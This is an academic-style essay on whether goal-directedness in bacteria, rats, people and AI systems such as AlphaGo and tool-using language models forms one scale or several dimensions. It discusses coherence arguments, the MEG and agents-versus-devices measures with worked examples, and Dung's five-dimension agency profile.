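# Goal-directedness in organisms and machines: one scale or several dimensions

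## What directed behaviour is, and the question of one scale or several

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal. Biologists attribute it to cells and migrating birds, psychologists to rats and people, engineers to control systems, and AI researchers to programs that plan and act. They often treat it as a matter of degree. A rat seems more goal-directed than a thermostat, and a person more than a rat, as if all three belonged on one scale from weak agency to strong. Researchers disagree about whether that scale exists. Some have built measures that give any system a single number, while others think the term covers several properties that need not increase together.

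A neutral term helps here. *Directed behaviour* is behaviour that tends towards some outcome and adjusts when something disturbs it, whatever produces it. Five systems that show it will recur throughout:

- The bacterium *E. coli* swims up a sugar gradient. It cannot steer. It swims straight for a while, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims for longer when the concentration is rising.
- A laboratory rat presses a lever that delivers food.
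- A person with an addiction goes on seeking a drug, often with great skill and often against their own wish to stop.
- AlphaGo, the Go program with which the company DeepMind beat a world-class player in 2016, picks moves that make a win more likely, and does nothing else.
- A language model that acts through tools (a web browser, say, or a code editor) takes an instruction, calls the tools, checks the results and carries on until the task looks complete.

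### Purpose as feedback

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the modern discussion of directed behaviour to a Second World War weapons project, in which Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing an error.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because it is directed to no final condition, although its maker had a purpose. By contrast, a target-seeking torpedo repeatedly registers the gap between its course and the target and turns to reduce it. Engineers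 call this negative feedback, because the signal from the goal restrains movements that would otherwise overshoot. If the correction is too strong, each swing is wider than the last and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and his colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to the mouth.

They also graded feedback by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows a source without predicting anything. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, which takes one prediction, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target. This looks like an early version of the single scale, and they suggested that people may differ from other mammals by reaching higher orders of prediction. But in the same paper they conceded that their divisions used different kinds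 of criteria and that other, independent classifications were possible.

Feedback has trouble explaining the pursuit of goals that do not exist. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, recall the philosopher Israel Scheffler's 1959 objection that people can search for the Holy Grail even though no signal from it corrects their course. Ferreira (2026), in the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that feedback accounts for behaviour once a target is active, but leaves open how one target among many becomes active and whether the system should act at all. For a language model with tools, the user's instruction usually settles both questions beforehand.

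### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of biology settled on two signs of a goal in the path a system takes, persistence and plasticity. *Persistence* is returning to the course towards an outcome after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different means. A torpedo shows persistence if it turns back towards a ship after passing whales draw it off course. It shows plasticity if it can reach the ship from the south as well as from the west.

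Lee and McShea turned both into measurements. For persistence they count the moves that bring an entity closer to the goal (G) out of all its moves (N), and correct for R, the chance that a randomly moving entity would make a good move in the same place:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

An entity that always approaches the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0. The plasticity score is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of a line fitted to path length against starting distance over many runs. If each extra metre of starting distance adds one metre to the path, Q is 1; if it adds three, Q is a third.

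The persistence measure for *E. coli* in a narrow channel was about 0.04 over most of the channel. R is one half there, so about 52 moves in 100 went up the gradient, compared with 50 expected by chance. That is a very small bias for a textbook case of directed behaviour, and a reason not to read much into how purposeful something looks.

Lee and McShea also argue that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, so goal-directedness, like intelligence, may be a composite. They imagine a man who zigzags towards his goal, with nearly every step bringing him slightly closer. His persistence is high, but his plasticity is low because his path is long. A woman who mostly dawdles but occasionally makes a long, straight dash for the goal has low persistence and high plasticity. The example works only if steps differ in size or angle. On a line with equal steps and a constant bias, the two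 measures coincide. An entity that moves towards the goal with probability p gets 2p − 1 steps closer per move on average, so it needs about d/(2p − 1) moves to reach the goal from distance d and scores 2p − 1 on both measures. An experimenter may therefore find one property or two, depending on the setting.

Neither property is enough to pick out goals. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after every push, from any side, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the marble by requiring a goal-directed system to have several parts that compensate for changes in one another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks that such attempts to fix the definition have failed so far. He argues that behaviour alone falls far short of determining which goal a process has. People, whom everyone counts as goal-directed, also often drop one aim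 and take up another instead of persisting.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers how an observer might predict the moves of a chess computer. The observer could trace the machine's electrical states (the physical stance) or follow its program (the design stance). Both methods were already hopeless against the best machines of the time, and an opponent did better to ask which move would be most rational, given the aim of winning and the position on the board. The same is true for AlphaGo's opponents. Predicting a system in this way, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, is the *intentional stance*.

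*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. We then predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. For example, we can predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese, without knowing anything about mouse brains.

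One objection to the intentional stance is that it works for everything. A lectern stays put, as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answers that ascribing beliefs to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict already. But by that test, a clever engineer gains nothing from ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, and a sufficiently clever Martian physicist would gain nothing from ascribing them to us. Dennett replies that adopting the stance is optional, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. A Martian who computed every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss the real pattern that countless different movements of finger and tongue would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

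Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a condition that excludes the thermostat more firmly. The goal must unify behaviours that a description of mechanism does not. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different cues, and no physiological description is likely to show what these behaviours have in common that others lack. A thermostat fails the condition because one simple mechanism covers all the cases.

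### Goal, policy and utility function

Later measures need more precise versions of these ideas. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the example of a Mr Jones, who can turn on his sprinkler or leave it off. His *goal* is green grass. His *policy* is the rule that determines his action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. For instance, he might water in dry weeks but not in wet ones. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes he prefers. If green grass has a utility of 10, brown grass has a utility of 0, and watering subtracts 1, then in a dry week he gets 9 by watering and 0 by leaving the sprinkler off. In a wet week he gets 9 by watering and 10 by leaving it off, so watering only in dry weeks is the best policy for this utility function.

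Now suppose someone replaces the lawn with a grass that stays green without water, so the best policy is never to water. If Mr Jones stops, the effect on the grass was driving his behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues regard this kind of adaptation as the most important feature of an agent. If he keeps watering in dry weeks, a utility function that rewards the watering itself fits him better. Before the change, the two functions predicted exactly the same actions, so watching him could not have distinguished them. The bacteria faced a similar test, because the attractant in their channel was a chemical that they cannot metabolise. Their behaviour therefore fits the goal of reaching a higher concentration rather than the goal of getting food.

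### Three questions inside one

"How goal-directed is it?" can be a question about prediction, about mechanism or about ownership, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

Prediction concerns how well a goal accounts for what a system does. Dennett's work addresses this, and MacDermott measures it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

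*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes predicting an agent through the stance from studying its mechanism, meaning how the agent represents its goal and uses it. Okasha gives the example of *Portia*, a hunting spider that makes long detours to reach its prey and even loses sight of it on the way. Experiments show that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, although it seems to plan. We can predict its behaviour well by assigning it a goal, even though it doesn't do the planning that the goal suggests. Similarly, it may be unclear whether a rat presses a lever because it currently wants the food (goal-directed control) or merely because pressing was rewarded before (habitual control). The confusion between behaviour and mechanism is old. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the method in their paper behaviouristic and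 deliberately left out internal structure, but Lee and McShea classify the same paper under mechanism because a feedback loop is a mechanism.

Ownership is about whose goal it is. Ferreira sorts artificial agents by whether somebody holds a mandate over them, meaning a revocable authorisation to act on that person's behalf. A coding agent working for a developer is delegated, while a program that plays games against itself is autonomous, even if its goal came from outside. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's authority but need not change its code, so ownership can vary while prediction and mechanism stay the same. The question is different for the person with an addiction, who may sincerely say that getting the drug is not what they want, even if that goal predicts their day very well.

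### Two definitions of an agent

Computer scientists have their own pair of terms, which a reader could easily mistake for the ends of a scale. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, an influential survey, distinguish a "weak" and a "stronger" notion of agency. Under the weak notion an agent is a hardware or software system with four properties:

- *autonomy*: it runs without direct intervention by people and has some control over its actions and internal state;
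- *social ability*: it interacts with other agents through some communication language;
- *reactivity*: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there;
- *pro-activeness*: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does more than respond.

The stronger notion keeps all four and adds that researchers describe or build the system in terms they normally apply to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

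These are two usages of a word. The "weak" definition requires less, as a weak assumption does in logic, so a system that meets the stronger one has not thereby scored higher on anything. Nor do the two notions give a ranking of the five systems. On a strict reading, AlphaGo fails even the weak notion because it lacks social ability, although belief and desire are the natural terms for predicting its play. A rat has a better claim to beliefs than most software, but it is not a hardware or software system, as the definition requires. The usefulness of mental terms also depends on the observer. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can consistently describe as an obliging agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The description sounds absurd because we know how a switch works. They remark that the more we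 know about a system, the less we need such descriptions. Our need for them would therefore be a poor measure of the system itself.

### The rival views

The *single-scale view* holds that agents can be ranked from weak to strong by one quantity. The *profile view* holds that each system has an *agency profile*, a list of its values on several separate dimensions, which no single ranking can adequately represent. MacDermott and colleagues count eight dimensions, and the philosopher Leonard Dung counts five.

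Much of the evidence people cite is compatible with both one scale and several dimensions. MacDermott and colleagues themselves place a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. One system has *dominance* over another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Any reasonable single score would then put the two in the same order. Dennett describes a thermostat that slowly gains the ability to see when occupants are shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for cheap fuel. It moves smoothly towards having real beliefs, but only because he adds to its senses and its powers of action together. The two views disagree about pairs of systems in which each is higher than the other on some dimension. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which surpasses people in coherence, the steadiness with which it pursues one goal, but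 has far fewer actions open to it.

Both views may be wrong. Okasha takes seriously the idea that the things we call goal-directed share little beyond how we react to them, since people readily see purpose where there is none. He thinks goal-directedness is real only if some common inner feature underlies it, most plausibly a representation of the goal that helps produce the behaviour.

If there is something to measure, the single-scale view would gain support if measures built on different principles ranked the same systems in the same order, even when conditions changed, or if training that raised one dimension reliably raised the rest. A formula that combines the dimensions into one number would not be enough without a reason for its weights, since any list of scores can be averaged. The profile view would gain support if better measurement still found pairs of systems in which each scored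 higher than the other on some dimension, or if interventions shifted one dimension and left the others unchanged. The best evidence for it would be two systems with equal overall scores that later behaved differently, in a way predicted from their profiles.

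## Goal-directedness as a single measurable quantity

Decision theory gives the best reason to expect a single scale. If all agents approached the same ideal as they became more capable, we could rank them by how close they were to it. That ideal is usually taken to be the expected-utility maximiser, an agent that takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Some researchers instead compute a number directly from what a system does, without comparing it to an ideal.

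### The coherence argument

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs a line of reasoning behind the claim that advanced AI will pursue goals. In outline:

1. An agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return.
2. Capable agents avoid this, because they are good at getting what they want or because whoever built or selected them removed the fault.
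3. Capable agents therefore come close to maximising expected utility.
4. Maximising expected utility is much the same as pursuing a goal, namely the outcomes with the highest utility.

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If it starts with tea, a trader can sell it juice, then coffee, then tea again, leaving it with the same drink and three pennies fewer. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Refusing all three trades dominates accepting them, just as one profile can dominate another.

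If the argument works, it supports the single-scale view by explaining why different signs of agency would increase together. An agent that stops working against itself wastes less, so it should pursue its goals more steadily and get closer to achieving them. But the argument would only indicate which changes make an agent more goal-directed, without providing a unit to measure by how much. An agent's preferences either fit a utility function or they don't, and the amount an inconsistent agent loses depends on which trades it is offered.

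The mathematics comes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent;
- *transitivity*: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z;
- *independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still does so when a gamble mixes each of them with the same chance of Z;
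- *continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gambles between X and Z beat Y and others lose to it.

The theorem doesn't concern exploitation, as *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. The essay also argues that an agent can avoid money pumps without having complete preferences. For example, someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. They aren't indifferent, because adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't make them prefer it to the album. They are then offered the egg plus a dollar, knowing that if they refuse, they can choose between the album and the egg alone. If they refuse and then pick the egg alone, they have lost a dollar for nothing. But their preferences don't require that choice. They can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, and take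 the album.

This rule never makes them act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they can reason backwards from the last one. It also protects them from every money pump that targets incomplete preferences. Yet no utility function describes them, because it would have to rank the egg above, below or level with the album. The best money-pump arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to these agents. The pressure to avoid exploitation may therefore leave agents short of the ideal, still unable to put all outcomes in one order even though they lose nothing.

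### Any behaviour maximises something

The last step of the argument, from maximising utility to pursuing a goal, has a different weakness. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the agent does next, given its complete history so far, and 0 to everything else. Even a creature that lies on the floor and twitches maximises a function of this kind. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen into a money pump if they wanted the trip, and rationality alone doesn't settle what an agent may want. So knowing only that something maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour, and gives us no grounds for calling a rat more goal-directed than the twitching creature.

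Grace accepts the construction but gives two replies. First, an argument about what AI systems will be like concerns probabilities, and a consideration can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Second, coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences, so inventing a utility function that fits the behaviour doesn't show that the agent is coherent.

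Grace's example is an assistant program that deals with a gym on its user's behalf. It offers $5 a week for a membership, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for coming only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less access than it could have had for $5. If the program has separate preferences for a membership, a better membership and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, even though we could say that it wanted exactly this sequence. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a rival program that doesn't waste money has an advantage over it. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One is happy to stay, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second couple to drive off eventually.

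She also guesses that such changes will probably lead an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones to settle on about twelve, and that the agent is unlikely to come to prefer one peculiar sequence of trades. If so, most such changes would leave an agent with roughly its old aims and less internal conflict, which would make it better at pursuing them.

I think this answers Shah well on what to expect from AI, but it gives less support to a single scale. It depends on what is inside the agent, so it moves the discussion from prediction to mechanism. The size of the force is also unknown. Grace notes that people remain stubbornly incoherent on the Allais paradox, a standard pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate independence. She also describes an agent that may become less goal-directed as it becomes more coherent. It first wants balls inconsistently,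 then comes to want, consistently, to ride a dolphin in a world without dolphins. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes a similarly modest claim, that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, if an agent starts with a minimal degree of goal-directedness.

### Agents and devices

Some utility function fits any behaviour, even a creature's twitching, so a measure based on behaviour needs more than a good fit. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining what a system does. One treats it as a *device*, described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and the other as an *agent*, described by a function that it tries to maximise. We could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's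 laws give us directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The agent description works better for the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves. This part is purely reactive and can play at a high level without looking ahead, but "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list of numbers that a mechanical description would require.

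In the general version of the method, every description starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This gives a reply to Shah, because a utility function that rewards each particular twitch has to list the twitches, so it is no shorter than a direct description of them. One difficulty is that a device description can include a small program that plans like an agent. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising computing time as well, which would lower the weight of device descriptions that contain such a program.

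The two kinds of explanation start with equal odds. If A is the probability that the agent explanations together give to the observed actions, and D is the probability that the device explanations give to them, then by Bayes' rule:

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons and made mistakes at some constant rate. The method classified running in circles and following the walls as device behaviour. It classified a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. Random movement fitted both explanations badly, and the method gave the triangle an 8% chance of being an agent.

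The probability measures how sure an observer should be that a goal explains the path, and an inefficient system can leave the observer surer than an efficient one. One triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, while another went straight to the magenta balloon. The first triangle was much less efficient, yet its odds of being an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and the longer path supplied more evidence.

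The other triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. This path strongly favored the device explanation if the observer assumed that an agent never changes its goal, but it favored the agent explanation just as strongly if the observer allowed occasional changes.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott also starts from Dennett, but his measure, MEG, takes one proposed goal at a time and compares it with random choice instead of with a device. In his simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares, smells cheese on the left or on the right with equal probability, and moves one way. The calculation has four steps:

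1. Draw a causal model. Here the cheese's position affects the mouse's movement, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose the decision to study and a utility function. Here the decision is the movement, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Work out how an agent with that utility function would behave at every level of competence. For each average utility that it could reach, take the most random policy that reaches it.
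4. Find the policy in this family that best predicts the real behaviour, and subtract the accuracy of a blind guess.

The third step gives the measure its name, since entropy measures randomness. A less random policy would include habits that the goal doesn't explain. Including every level of competence allows an incompetent mouse to count as somewhat goal-directed.

For a single decision, the policies in the family have the form

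p(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s))

Here s is what the agent observes, d is an action, U is the expected utility of that action, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β stands for reliability. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β rises it makes fewer mistakes. For a chain of decisions, U also has to include the value of the choices still to come. The score is then

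MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over decisions, and E is the average over what the system really does.

Take a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model fits best when it also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which happens when β is the natural logarithm of 2. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores log(1/0.5), which is 1 bit. MacDermott reports 0.19 and 0.69 because he uses natural logarithms, and dividing both by 0.69 gives the same results in bits. (He labels the first policy 0.8, which is its success rate. Its expected utility is 0.6.)

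MacDermott proves that the measure has three desirable properties. First, multiplying every utility by the same number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged, which matters because utilities have no natural unit. If β were always 1, rewriting the perfect mouse's utilities as +2 and −2 would make it look more goal-directed. Second, the score ranges from 0, when choices are random, to the sum of log n over all decisions, when the policy is the single best one. Third, a system scores 0 for any utility that its decisions cannot affect.

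The proof of the first property also covers multiplication by a negative number so, oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit for the utility function that rewards getting it. MacDermott defends this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident, and mentions that one could give worse-than-random behaviour a negative score.

The sum over decisions matters more for a single scale. A mouse that makes ten separate choices at 80% scores 2.8 bits, while a mouse that makes two perfect choices scores 2. The careless mouse scores higher because it had more chances to act. MacDermott interprets MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. On that reading the ranking is right, since ten fairly good choices are harder to attribute to luck than two perfect ones. But it is the wrong ranking of how consistently the mice pursue cheese. Dividing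 by the number of choices gives the careless mouse 0.28 bits per choice and the other mouse 1, which reverses the order.

MacDermott tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent tries to get from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff between them. Wind sometimes pushes the agent upwards. The best policy scored 37.8 (in natural units) when the goal was a single square, but only 18.9 when the goal covered four squares, because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of goal-directedness.

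Policies that made mistakes scored much lower. One with an error rate of only 10% scored 2.4, while the best policies all scored at least 16.8. This is probably because MEG models a goal-directed agent as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and these policies were as likely to err beside the cliff as elsewhere. Orseau and colleagues instead model an agent's mistakes as equally likely everywhere, so a system that makes mistakes at random could look strongly goal-directed on their measure and hardly at all on MEG.

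### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on MacDermott's mouse.

One of the grids contains no cheese. MacDermott's proof gives the mouse in it a score of 0, even though every route is equally good for getting cheese and the definition therefore seems to make every agent goal-directed towards everything beyond its reach. If no policy changes the expected utility, the family of predicted policies contains only random choice, which can't predict better than itself. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. The behaviours do tie, but if the score measures evidence, the tie means only that none of them provides any evidence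 of goal-directedness. It would cause trouble only if someone divided each score by the best attainable one, which would mean dividing zero by zero.

MEG cannot distinguish a mouse that badly wants cheese from one that doesn't care if neither can affect whether it gets any. MacDermott accepts this, and says that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean it is absent. Measures that account for capability, such as the one Everitt and colleagues built for language models, address part of the problem.

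The second example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that MacDermott's result may not apply here, because one can model the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. His theorem, as stated, requires that no causal path run from the decision to the utility. But the proof assumes only that every policy has the same expected utility, which is true here, so the score is again 0. If moving away could delay the mouse's death, and the utility function rewarded delay, the score could be positive, and that would be correct.

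Their objection about how finely we specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or only to claim it. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. MacDermott's own results confirm the difficulty. When the goal in CliffWorld covered four squares, the best policy always headed for the nearest ones. MEG was 18.9 for the goal that had shaped the policy, but about 35 when a search over possible utility functions could settle on a narrower goal. Someone who relied on the highest score would therefore attribute to the agent a narrower goal than the one that had shaped its policy.

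MacDermott also proves that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, its score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. An agent pursuing an outcome next week will therefore score at least as high for the state tomorrow that leads to it, so the score cannot distinguish means from ends. One could try to tell them apart by changing the situation, as with Mr Jones's lawn, for example by swapping the cheese for something else yellow or moving the nearest goal square. MacDermott suggests extending MEG in this way but leaves it to future work. Such tests could rule out particular rival descriptions, but there will always be finer descriptions that nobody has tested.

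The last variation adds a second mouse. The mice decide simultaneously, and each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Each decision now depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's models don't allow. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

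One reply is that real mice react to each other with a slight delay, so a model with separate time steps has no loop. Another is that an experimenter who wants a score for one mouse can hold the other's policy fixed and treat it as part of the environment, since computing MEG requires only running policies in that environment and observing the results. But the mouse's score then depends on its partner's policy, and could change if the partner learned to respond differently.

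### Looking for goals in the weights

If behaviour doesn't determine a system's goal, the system's internals might. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this too. They trained up to 1,000 small linear neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks with artificial data. Both tasks were easy enough for the networks to master. They then trained classifiers called probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear probes both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can implement the same goal.

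The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A network's weights determine what it does, so if the two groups of networks classify the same points differently, the weights must contain that difference, even if these probes missed it. Reordering a network's hidden units, for example, rearranges its weights without changing what it does, so a probe on raw weights has to learn to ignore the order. Rajcic and Søgaard also did not repeat the test from the earlier work they criticise, which trained probes on activations, the values inside a network while it runs.

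It's also doubtful whether the two tasks amount to two goals. All the networks learned to sort points correctly and differed in which points they saw. None of them acted on anything or had to recover from a disturbance. The result suggests that one can't read a goal off a list of weights, but it is little evidence about whether an agent that plans has an internal state that represents its goal.

### Frames of reference

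The dispute over objectivity is narrower than it appears. Orseau and colleagues themselves describe the choice between agent and device as relative to the observer, because it depends on what the observer already knows and can compute. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the use of the measures, but only where the assumptions are reasonable and researchers state them openly.

Abel and colleagues generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), which takes the viewpoint of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency needs a reference frame. Whoever makes the measurement has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, what counts as the source of an action, which goals to consider and what counts as adapting.

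A system's MEG score can depend heavily on these decisions. If the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott therefore thinks that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. If the experimenter leaves out the variable that the system actually optimises, the score may be far too low. Two policies that differ only in their first move may also get very different scores, because that move can lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment.

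The results are still not arbitrary, because once someone has fixed the variables, the utility function and the environment, the MEG of a given policy is a mathematical fact. Speed is also relative, but once we have chosen a frame of reference, we can be right or wrong about how fast a train is going. Dennett defended the intentional stance in the same way.

Scores are hard to compare between systems that have no frame in common. A mouse with two options can score at most 1 bit per decision, while the first move in Go offers 361 legal moves and a maximum of about 8.5 bits. AlphaGo could therefore outscore the mouse by a wide margin because Go has more legal moves. Dividing each score by its maximum removes this effect, but the result still depends on how finely the experimenter divides up the options. It also gives the mouse's hunt for cheese and AlphaGo's attempt to win equal weight without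 justification.

### What each number answers

The same mice can show how far two single numbers agree. Suppose that one mouse chooses correctly eight times out of ten, with one mistake on each side, and another chooses correctly both times out of two. For the agents-and-devices measure, let the device be any rule that responds to the side on which the cheese lies, and let the only possible goal be to get the cheese. The formulas then give these results:

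| Measure | Eight out of ten | Two out of two |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, total | 2.8 bits | 2 bits |
| MEG, per choice | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Probability of being an agent | 65% | 57% |

Total MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour gives that it serves a particular goal and isn't random. MEG per choice measures how reliably the system's actions fit that goal. The probability from Orseau and colleagues indicates whether a given observer should explain the behaviour by a goal or by a rule. This probability stays modest for both mice because "go towards the smell" explains their behaviour nearly as well as "get the cheese". Even a mouse that made ten correct choices out of ten, five on each side, would have a probability of only 77%, although its MEG would be the highest possible.

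So these measures can rank systems once we have settled the question and the frame, but the rankings differ from one question to another. The measures also miss differences in how a system produces its behaviour. Two Go programs that chose the same moves in every position would get identical scores on all three lines of the table, even if one searched many moves ahead and the other only reacted to the board.

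## Accounts that split agency into several dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes a system's agency profile as a point in a space with five dimensions. A profile can list planning separately, so unlike a measure of behaviour, it can distinguish two Go programs that choose the same moves but differ in planning.

### Dung's five dimensions

- *Goal-directedness.* A system has this minimally if there are states that it seeks in many kinds of situation and maintains when something disturbs them. Dung understands "seeks" as Dennett does, so it is enough that ascribing the goal helps us predict, understand or control the system. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances. So does a chess program, whose moves we can sometimes predict by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it keeps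 seeking. The high form requires goal-directed control. The system represents how good each outcome would be and which actions lead to it, and picks the action with the highest expected value.
- *Autonomy.* A minimally autonomous system starts acting without anyone deliberately activating it. All animals do this, and so do computer-controlled characters in video games, but a television doesn't, and ChatGPT waits for a prompt. A highly autonomous system also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop behaviour and goals that no designer gave it. Cats are highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives.
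- *Efficacy.* This is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A language model that only produces text has none, because a person has to act on its output. A system has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises, and high efficacy if it achieves its goals in the physical world without assistance or monitoring. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on everything else.
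- *Planning.* The minimal form is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means valuing a state for what it makes possible later. Reinforcement-learning systems have it because their training favours the largest total reward, even at the cost of an immediate one. Scrub jays are Dung's example among animals. A hard-wired sequence of steps doesn't count, however long it is. Higher forms require coherent plans over longer periods.
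- *Intentionality.* This is the ability to act for reasons. For Dung it is enough that a system has beliefs, which it can combine with one another and revise in the light of new evidence, and that it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. His examples are humans and perhaps some intelligent animals. He doesn't define a minimal form, but he calls reflection the highest level, so beliefs without reflection presumably come lower.

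The philosopher Patrick Butlin uses a less demanding standard for acting for reasons. He argues that some reinforcement-learning systems already meet it, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions and choose accordingly. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, which his first dimension already covers. Dung also leaves consciousness out of all five dimensions, partly because it is so hard to investigate that including it would make judgements about agency equally contestable.

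### How the dimensions fit together

A system must have minimal goal-directedness to score anything on the other four dimensions. Dung considers a robot that picks its movements at random. Nobody has to start it or move it, and he admits that strictly speaking it acts independently. He still gives it no score for autonomy or efficacy, because independence serves no systematic purpose in a system without its own goals. A system without minimal goal-directedness is therefore not an agent.

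Dung claims that the other four dimensions are conceptually independent. We can imagine a system that is high on any selection of them and low on the rest, such as a program that plans very well but does nothing until someone asks it a question. The dimensions may still be correlated in practice, as height and weight are, and Dung expects advanced planning to go with general intelligence. If all four nearly always rose together, a single score would lose little information.

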